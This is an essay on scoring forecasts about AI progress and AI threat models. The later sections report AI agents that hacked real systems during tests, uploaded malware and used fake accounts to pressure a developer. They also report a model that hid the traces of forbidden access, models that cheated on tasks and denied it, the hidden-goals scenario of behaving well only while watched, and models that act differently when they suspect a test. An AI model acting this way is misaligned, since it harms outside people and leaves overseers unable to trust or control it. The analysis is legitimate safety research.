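One way to model a shared cause is to assume that AI progress was going to be either fast or ordinary. Each of the four results had a 70% chance if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was ordinary. Both groups accept those chances and disagree only about the pace, with experts giving fast progress a 30% chance and superforecasters giving it 7%. These numbers are invented, but they produce average forecasts of 24.5% for the experts and 9.6% for the superforecasters, close to the groups' real averages. Both groups then update after every result.

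| Result | Experts' probability, given the results so far | Superforecasters' probability, given the results so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.5% | 9.6% | 2.6 |
| Second | 60.7% | 38.4% | 1.6 |
| Third | 69.2% | 65.9% | 1.05 |
| Fourth | 69.9% | 69.7% | 1.00 |
| All four | | | 4.3 |

After two surprises, both groups are nearly convinced that progress is fast, so the last two results hardly distinguish them. The total of 4.3 is almost exactly 30% divided by 7%, the ratio of the probabilities they originally gave to fast progress. A different invented model would give a different total. For example, if ordinary progress could never have produced any of these results, the groups would have to give fast progress about 35% and 14% to keep the same average forecasts, and the total would be only about 2.5.

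So the evidence is probably closer to the range of 2:1 to 4:1 than to 65:1. An undecided person should end up about 70% or 80% sure, not 98%.

When nobody has modelled the causes, a cruder method is to give related questions less weight, as *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* does when it compares AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters. Giving each of the four questions a quarter of its normal weight turns 65 to 1 into 2.8 to 1. The weights are a matter of judgement, however, and Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for a difference in forecasting skill has no widely accepted version for many related forecasts. It would be better to ask forecasters, before the deadline, for their probability of the second result if the first one happens.

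Even 4 to 1 would be evidence about the two groups rather than two worldviews. For some AI questions, the "experts" in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* include people who study existential risk in general and specialists in other fields, as well as AI specialists. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. On the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of their estimates roughly tripled over the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found much more agreement about near-term AI results than about AI risk, so the groups' forecasts on these four questions provide little evidence about the most important disagreement, which is over AI risk.

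The choice of questions also favours the experts. Adding the tournament's climate questions, on which the superforecasters were more accurate, would lower the ratio.

### The price of being vague

The logarithmic score penalises a worldview for being so vague that it can never be wrong. Suppose a focused worldview gives a 60% chance that an AI company's revenue next year will be between $30 billion and $40 billion. A vague one spreads its probability evenly from zero to $100 billion, which puts 10% on the same range. If revenue comes in at $34 billion, the evidence favours the focused worldview by 6 to 1. If the vague one had spread its probability evenly from zero to $1 trillion, it would have put only 1% on that range, and the evidence would favour the focused worldview by 60 to 1.

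A vague forecast sometimes scores better than a focused one. If revenue reaches $75 billion, which is in a range the focused worldview gave a 1% chance, the first vague forecast wins by 10 to 1.

On yes-or-no questions, the vaguest answer is 50%. Suppose a rival gives 80% to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Compared with someone who answered 50% every time, the rival gains a factor of 1.6 on each of the eight and loses a factor of 2.5 on each of the other two, which leaves it about 7 to 1 ahead.

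This penalty seems fair when forecasters choose their own ranges, but it is much less fair when an organiser has to choose one for an essay that contains no numbers. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with an unknown quantity that the data place between −1 and 1. The modeller's initial range is already about ten times wider than that. Widening it by a further factor of ten or a hundred hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's probability by roughly the same factor. Two organisers who read Narayanan and Kapoor equally carefully could therefore reach very different verdicts just because one of them allowed for revenue of $1 trillion. Dawid and Musio show that such choices usually matter little once there are plenty of data, but with only a dozen AI questions, a factor of ten could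 easily determine the result.

### The price of being precise

A precise worldview has the opposite problem, since one bad miss can cancel a long run of successes. Suppose a worldview like the one behind "AI 2027" beats its rival by 1.5 to 1 on each of nine questions about automated research, which puts it 38 to 1 ahead. The tenth question is whether the leading company will be less than three months ahead of its competitors. The rival's forecasters give this a 50% chance, while the first worldview's forecasters, who have a particular story in mind, give it 0.5%. If it happens, the ratio on that question is 100 to 1 against the first worldview, which finishes 2.6 to 1 behind even though the size of a company's lead was not central to its theory.

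If they had given it 0%, their score would be minus infinity, and no later success could raise it. An influenza forecasting contest in the United States avoided this by setting a minimum score of −10, the natural logarithm of about 1 in 22,000. But Bracher and colleagues note that the score is then no longer proper. A forecaster can lower a 1-in-30,000 chance to zero without further penalty and move that probability to a more likely outcome.

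A better remedy is for forecasters to allow, before the deadline, for the chance that they have misunderstood their own theory. If those in the example had raised their probability from 0.5% to 3%, they would still have been about 2.3 to 1 ahead after the miss. This allowance should be largest on questions that their causal story barely covers.

### What if every worldview is wrong?

Bayes' rule compares the worldviews on a list, and the right one may not be on it. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The analyst doesn't know this and has eight candidate models, none of them correct, which are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8.

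Bayesian model averaging combines the models' predictions, weighting each model by its probability after the data. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model centred on 3, because it is the closest to the truth. According to Dawid and Musio, the log likelihood ratio between two models grows with each observation, on average, by the difference between their distances from the truth. For these bell curves the distance is half the squared gap between the centres, which is 0.08 for the model at 3 and 0.18 for the model at 4, so the natural log of the ratio grows by 0.1 per observation. After 30 observations the typical odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the model at 3, and after 100 they are about 22,000 to 1, which leaves the analyst almost certain of a false model.

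Yao and colleagues recommend a different method, called stacking, for cases like this. Instead of asking which model is true, stacking looks for the mixture of models that would have predicted best. It chooses weights *w*, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to make this as large as possible:

sum over all outcomes of log(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … )

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first model gave to that outcome before seeing it. In the bell-curve example, with plenty of data, the best mixture puts roughly 60% on the model at 3 and 40% on the model at 4. It predicts better than either model alone.

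Stacking also handles near copies of a model well. If someone adds a second model centred on 4, Bayesian averaging with equal starting weights doubles the weight of that prediction, while stacking's combined forecast stays the same. That would be useful for AI, where one popular scenario can lead to a dozen slightly different ones.

But stacking can only mix the forecasts it has. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, stresses that a weighted mixture can't reproduce a truth that isn't itself a mixture of the available models. Suppose the explosion worldview gives fast AI research and fast adoption a 90% chance each, the normal technology worldview gives them 10% each, and both treat the two as independent. Research then turns out to be fast and adoption slow. The explosion worldview gave this combination 90% × 10%, or 9%, and normal technology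 gave it 10% × 90%, also 9%, so every mixture of the two gives it 9% as well. Getting a higher probability requires adding a worldview in which fast research with slow adoption is more likely.

Stacking is also unreliable with little data. After a single question, it puts all the weight on whichever worldview gave the outcome a higher probability, even if the forecasts were 51% and 50%. Bayesian averaging would barely change the weights. For the first few rounds of an AI contest, simple likelihood ratios are probably safer, as long as nobody reads them as the probability that a worldview is true.

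#### Scoring "none of these"

Adding "none of these" to the list doesn't fix this, because Bayes' rule requires the probability that "none of these" gave to the outcome, and nobody can say what that is. Statisticians call a problem M-open when they know the true model isn't on the list but can't write it down.

Suppose someone assigns a 45% probability to the explosion worldview, 45% to the normal technology worldview and 10% to "none of these". Then something happens that had a 10% chance under the explosion worldview and a 5% chance under the normal technology worldview.

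| Probability that "none of these" gave to the event | Explosion afterwards | Normal technology afterwards | "None of these" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 38% | 19% | 43% |

The last column depends almost entirely on a made-up number. But explosion is twice as likely as normal technology in both rows, so a contest can still be used to compare the named worldviews with each other.

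It can also check each worldview without any rival. Dawid describes a test that adds up how far the outcomes differ from the forecasts, then divides by the variation that the forecasts themselves imply:

*Z* = (events that happened − sum of the probabilities) / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*))

If a worldview gives 10% to each of 20 events, about two should happen. If six do, *Z* is 4 / √1.8, or about 3, and a correct worldview would do that badly only about 1% of the time. This would suggest that the worldview is missing something, even if it scored better than every rival. The test assumes that forecasters could update after each outcome. If they made all 20 forecasts on the same day, one surprise could have caused all six events.

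### How many questions would it take?

Odds of 20 to 1, which require 4.3 bits of evidence, are a reasonable target. They would move an undecided person to 95%, and someone who started at 5% to about 50%.

If every question favoured the same worldview, ratios of 2 would reach the threshold in 5 questions, ratios of 1.5 in 8 and ratios of 1.2 in 17. But even a correct worldview loses some questions. If A gives an event a 60% chance and B gives it 40%, the result favours A by 1.5 to 1 if the event happens and B by 1.5 to 1 if it doesn't. If A's probabilities are right, A wins six such questions in ten on average and loses four, for a net gain of only two.

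| Typical ratio | The two forecasts | Questions needed if A wins every one | Questions needed on average if A's probabilities are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% and 45% | 17 | 181 |
| 1.5 | 60% and 40% | 8 | 37 |
| 2 | 67% and 33% | 5 | 13 |

The last column shows why strongly discriminating questions are useful. One question with a ratio of 2 gives about as much evidence as 14 with a ratio of 1.2. These figures are averages, so the worse worldview can still be ahead by chance. After 37 questions with ratios of 1.5, the probability of that is about 11%.

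Long-shot questions give less evidence than they seem to. Yudkowsky stood to gain a full bit from the Olympiad bet, but if his 16% was correct, he had an 84% chance of losing an eighth of a bit instead. His expected gain was about 0.05 bits, so it would take about 87 independent bets of that kind to reach 20 to 1. This fits Christiano's comment during the discussion that he didn't think worldviews "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

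These counts assume the questions are independent. If every group of four gives only as much evidence as one independent question, the 37 questions needed become 148. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, which could supply that many. Spreading the questions over several years and over subjects as different as hospital adoption and chip spending would help. Forty benchmark questions that all resolve in the same December might contain only two or three independent surprises. If the ratios were around 1.5, an undecided observer would then still be well short of 20 to 1.

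## Can theories of how AI causes harm be scored?

Two people can agree about takeoff and still disagree about what would go wrong. One may fear that an AI will turn on its makers, and the other that a terrorist will use it. These are different threat models. Researchers can score a threat model before the disaster it predicts only if they can observe an earlier step in its causal path.

### Four causal chains

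In the hidden-goals model, training gives an AI a goal nobody intended. The AI understands that its developers would retrain it if they knew, so it behaves well while they are watching. Once people can no longer stop it, it acts on the goal. The more likely ending of "AI 2027" follows roughly this path.

In the wrong-target model, training rewards something slightly different from what people want, such as code that passes the tests whether or not it works, or it rewards finishing a task so heavily that the AI ignores the damage it does along the way. As people give such systems more access, the accidents get bigger, even if the AI hides nothing.

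In the misuse model, someone wants to do harm but lacks a skill, such as knowing how to grow a virus. AI supplies the skill, the person obtains whatever else the plan requires, and the attack succeeds.

The last path is gradual and requires no malicious actor. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI does the work, companies and states need people less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to do what its citizens want. Companies that don't keep people in charge outcompete those that do, then spend their money on influencing politics and culture, which makes the trend harder to reverse. Eventually people can't meaningfully affect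 what happens and may struggle to meet even basic needs.

| Threat model | Earliest step someone could observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | An AI behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, to serve a goal outside its task | Auditors who can reliably find goals planted on purpose keep finding none in ordinary models |
| Wrong target | An AI breaks a clear limit in order to finish its task | Violations get rarer in real use, even as AI takes on longer and harder tasks |
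| Misuse | Beginners with AI do much better at a dangerous skill than beginners with only the internet | Trials keep finding little advantage, or people with the skill keep failing at later steps |
| Gradual loss of influence | Employers and workers invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over | AI does much of the work, but people keep their share of income and their say over decisions |

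Kulveit and colleagues expect the fall in investment to begin before AI can do the jobs concerned. Workers' share of income is easier to measure, but it would fall later and can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Economic growth would be a poor test, because people could get richer for years while losing influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, they would be untested, so organisers should make the forecasts conditional on continued progress, as they would for computing power.

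### More than one can be right

Several threat models can be true at once, whereas a takeoff can't be both fast and slow. In a single year, a criminal could use one AI to attack a hospital, another AI could destroy a company's records while finishing a task, and people could keep losing influence over both organizations. Someone can consistently give a 60% chance that misuse will cause a major disaster by 2040 and a 60% chance that a reckless AI will.

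Each of the four threat models should therefore be compared with its own negation, so that you judge how likely the evidence is if the model is true and if it is false. The four probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, and one model can gain without another losing. Suppose you give the misuse model a 30% chance, and then a trial finds that beginners gain a lot from AI. If that result had a 90% chance with the model true and a 45% chance with it false, the model's probability rises to 46%. Your probability for hidden goals needn't change, since the trial provides almost no evidence about them.

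A single incident is different because it usually has one main cause. If an AI deletes a database and investigators find that it misread an instruction, they have less reason to suspect a hidden goal in that case, but they have learned very little about hidden goals in other systems.

Each threat model therefore needs its own questions and its own baseline. The most useful evidence is on points where two models predict different things. The hidden-goals and wrong-target models differ on whether an AI's failures serve a consistent purpose and on whether the AI hides them.

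### Coherent errors or a hot mess?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI's errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They gave an AI the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An AI's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. The measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. An AI that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and the score gets closer to 1 the more an AI's wrong answers vary.

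Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the less consistent their errors were. Longer attempts were also much more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't explained only by hard questions taking longer.

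Size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, although the second trend was noisy. The measure is a share, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall, as in this invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
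| Large model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the aim sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. I think their results are decent evidence about accidents but weak evidence against hidden goals. An AI with a secret plan has no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its plan wouldn't show up in these errors. The models they tested also date from 2025. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded the right things, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come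 to dominate as models improve, which is what the wrong-target model predicts.

### What the hacking incidents showed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

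In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional company. An internal research model got into an outside system and stopped after identifying the system as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it in less depth.

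In July, Anthropic said the models apparently believed their targets were simulated, because their written reasoning often included that claim. It later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps.

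The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there.

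Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cases, and no goals beyond the assigned task. These findings are close to what the wrong-target model predicts. An AI with a secret long-term plan would have little reason to attack a stranger's database to win an exercise, and a lot to lose if somebody noticed.

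A separate British case is less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious run, the model sent a malicious change to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Record notes that this agent relied mainly on deceiving people, unlike those in the other incidents.

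The deception served the task that the institute had set, whereas the hidden-goals model requires an AI to deceive its overseers about its goals. A forecasting question that asked only whether an AI would "deceive a human" would have counted this case as evidence for the wrong threat model.

The institute's researchers replayed the case in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's notes on its work so far, inserting up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four signs, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said an attack would hurt real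 people.

If a model should never attack but does so in a share *p* of identical runs, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 1 − *p*. A model that attacks in every run scores 0 because its error is completely consistent. In Anthropic's own simulation of an impossible hacking task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. If those runs count as repeats of one task, the scores are about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. Mythos 5 seems to have steadily pursued its assigned task at other people's expense, which fits neither a secret plan nor a hot mess of random errors.

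### Forecasts of misuse

The misuse model has the clearest early step, and the evidence on it has changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a trial in which the research organisation RAND asked 45 people to plan a biological attack. Groups with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than groups with only the internet. By February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had found that AI could bring people with little biological training up to expert level or beyond on some computer-based tasks. Anyone who lowered their probability of the misuse model after the first result should have raised it after the second. But neither study tested whether anyone could make a weapon, which takes more than knowledge.

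A few dated forecasts have also resolved. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* asked whether a major attack using LLMs would happen before 30 September 2024. The 32 forecasters put it at 35%, and the answer was no. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* gives the criteria for a version that ran to the end of that year. "Major" meant at least one death, $10 million of damage, or a hospital, government facility or large company unable to function. That version also resolved to no. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether a disaster of that size would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it about 1%, and it didn't happen.

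These results count only slightly against the misuse model. If a believer had given the first question 35% and a sceptic 5%, the "no" would favour the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.65, or about 1.5 to 1. The timing of a forecast matters too. The Metaculus forecast for the version that ran to the end of 2024 finished at 0.4%, when there was hardly any time left for an attack, so scoring that figure would reward people for knowing that the deadline was close.

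In November 2025, after all of those deadlines had passed, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). A forecaster could have been right that hackers would soon leave most of the work to AI but wrong about how much damage would follow. The Metaculus questions required both an important role for AI and serious damage. Separate questions about each step in the theory would show which one had failed.

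Counts of attempted misuse are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, from hacking and fraud to biology. The number of cases depends on both how many people attempt misuse and how hard the company looks for it.

Questions about accidents can also combine threat models. Metaculus forecasters have put a 40% chance on an AI malfunction killing at least 1,000 people or causing $200 billion of damage before 2032. Either a reckless AI or a scheming one could make the answer yes.

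### Would a hidden goal leave any trace?

The main objection to scoring the hidden-goals model is that an AI that hid its goals well would answer the exam questions, finish its tasks and leave no sign of concealment, just like an AI with no hidden goals. If investigators found nothing, the likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind.

There is some evidence that tests are becoming less informative in this way. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

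One reply is to train some models to have hidden goals and see whether auditors can find them. Suppose auditors catch 75% of these models and wrongly accuse 5% of ordinary ones. A model with a hidden goal then has a 25% chance of passing the audit, and an ordinary model has a 95% chance. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a hidden goal should lower that to about 3% if it passes. But goals that arise by accident might be better hidden. If auditors caught only 5% of models with such goals, the estimate should stay at 10%. So this test works only to the extent that planted goals resemble the ones people are worried about.

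Anthropic has done something similar with cheating. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its work was graded, then put it in a simplified simulation of an earlier attack. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The simulation can therefore detect at least one kind of bad training, though nobody had taught this model to hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues more broadly that experience with deliberately bad training makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "somewhat unlikely" in its models. The company needs several other arguments to reach its overall judgement of "very unlikely".

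Another reply comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI as it works. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview gave itself access to something off limits, removed the traces, and called this harmless tidying. Researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and manipulation. An AI's internal activity can evidently reveal misconduct even when its behavior looks innocent.

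But a model can hide an action without hiding a goal. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" the model had been trying to finish a user's task by unwanted means, and that Anthropic didn't see this behaviour in the final version. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a comparable finding from the UK institute, which tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. A cover-up is therefore compatible with the wrong-target model, so a question meant to test for hidden goals has to ask about a purpose outside the task.

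Interpretability tools also make mistakes. Anthropic warns that the tool it uses to translate a model's internal activity into English can produce fabricated claims. In the Mythos 5 incident, interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

People who believe in hidden goals can still earn credit from forecasts. Suppose they give a 10% chance that, within two years, auditors will find an ordinary model pursuing a secret goal outside its task, and sceptics give it 1%. A confirmed case would favour the believers by 10 to 1, while two years without one would favour the sceptics by only 1.1 to 1. If the believers think auditors would usually catch such a model, they should give a probability higher than 10%, and they would then lose more if auditors found nothing.

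## Can a worldview always explain its failed predictions?

If auditors search AI models for hidden goals and find none, someone who believes the models have hidden goals can say the auditors weren't good enough. That might be true or an excuse. The same problem arises for every worldview, because nobody can derive a forecast from a worldview alone. To get from "AI will speed up AI research" to "this company's models will improve twice as fast next year", a forecaster also has to assume that the company lets its researchers use its best models, that it has enough computing power for experiments, and that its test scores reflect real ability. These are called auxiliary assumptions.

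Suppose the year ends and the models have improved at their usual rate. Then the worldview or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failed prediction alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists can never test one hypothesis by itself, only a whole group of them. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs.

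Probabilities make the problem more manageable. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three assumptions a 90% chance and treats them as independent of each other and of the worldview. To keep things simple, the speed-up happens only if the worldview and all three assumptions are true. If *T* is the probability that all four are true, then after the forecast fails

new belief in the worldview = (old belief − *T*) / (1 − *T*)

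Someone who started at 70% has a *T* of 0.7 × 0.9³, or 0.51, and ends up at 39%. The same formula works for each assumption.

| Belief in the worldview before | Belief in the worldview after | Belief in each assumption after (90% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 80% |
| 20% | 6% | 88% |

Both the believer in the top row and the sceptic in the bottom row have followed Bayes' rule correctly, even though the believer mostly blames the assumptions and the sceptic mostly blames the worldview. People cheat if they wait until the prediction has failed to decide how likely their assumptions were. If the person in the middle row now says that each assumption was only 60% likely, their belief in the worldview falls from 70% to 65% instead of to 39%.

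### Lakatos's test

Sometimes a prediction fails because an auxiliary assumption is wrong. In the 1840s Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

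The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). A good repair makes new predictions, at least some of which come true, while a bad one only explains away the old failure. Le Verrier's repair for Uranus gave astronomers a specific place to look. If he had said only that something unknown must be disturbing the planet, he would have saved Newton's theory without predicting anything they could check. Vulcan was a respectable repair at first because astronomers could search for it, but the searches showed it wasn't there.

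Lakatos described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. In "AI 2027", the claim that AI can take over and accelerate AI research is close to the core, while the date when this happens is part of the belt.

Lakatos's test has no deadline, which is a serious weakness. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, looked like a clear counterexample for a century, until scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Someone who gave up on Prout's idea in 1860 would have missed something important. Lakatos therefore allowed people to keep working on a theory that was doing badly, as long as they didn't hide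 its failures.

### Each camp has an explanation ready

At CSET's workshop, people with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off with AI still short of human ability in some important areas. Toner and colleagues report that both views rely on assumptions that let their holders explain why progress will return to the path they expected, even after contrary evidence appears.

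For example, AI models have had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that performance will jump once engineers improve it.

The other example was the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. People who expect fast progress think each automated task helps to automate the next. People who expect slow progress can reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the tasks that are hard to automate sooner.

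Both explanations make new predictions, so they pass the first part of Lakatos's test. If bad software was the problem, an old model should do much better with new software. Scores on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, roughly tripled in 2025, but the models improved along with the software, so the increase doesn't show how much the software helped. Running a 2024 model with 2026 software would better isolate its effect.

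If AI is mainly good at tidy tasks, its benchmark results should be much better than its results at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimated that by September 2026 the best models should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

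This is a success for people who distrust benchmarks, but Naam also lists objections from critics. The index he used may not be the right measure, impossible tasks may have affected the results, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The last objection is easy to test in principle, because if it is right, Anthropic's own staff should be able to hand over much longer tasks. But Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

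Some of the most important evidence may also come very late. Toner and colleagues arrange research work on a ladder that runs from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that there may be little sign of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before AI can do everything. Until then, it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck doesn't exist or just hasn't started to matter. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb each lower rung, which would give at least some evidence earlier.

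### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026, both camps had new reports to explain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and reported that people remained involved even though AI was automating some of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

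These statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. AI could help at each step while people still set the overall pace, and "a major factor" could mean a 10% speed-up or a doubling.

Someone who expects an explosion can say that DeepMind measured its progress just before the loop started, and that Kavukcuoglu's remark is the first sign of it. Someone who expects slow progress can give more weight to the formal assessment than to the interview, and say that Kavukcuoglu was describing very good tools.

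Between these two statements, on 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

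Different analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues used that guess to calculate their 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. But Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Outsiders therefore can't check the step that matters most to the dispute.

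#### The same 12-fold speed-up, read two ways

Cotra tried to work out how much AI would have to help each researcher to double the overall pace. Better models come partly from more computing power for training, so if only research methods are getting a boost, they have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes two to three times. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and in Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

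progress in methods = √(labour × experimental computing power)

If experimental computing power stays on trend, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She thinks this fits surprisingly well with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them about 12 times faster.

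Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, using a sevenfold speed-up. He later worked out that this would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. The 98% fits a rule that a team has to be 49 times bigger to work seven times faster, so one researcher in 49 could do the whole team's work with AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that figure is too high to believe.

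OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3. That is far below 12, though it excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

Tadepalli's other main objection is to an auxiliary assumption. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a big part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, if that computing power is twice what the usual trend would give, tripling the speed of progress takes 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine times. Tadepalli cites another model in which that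 doubling alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

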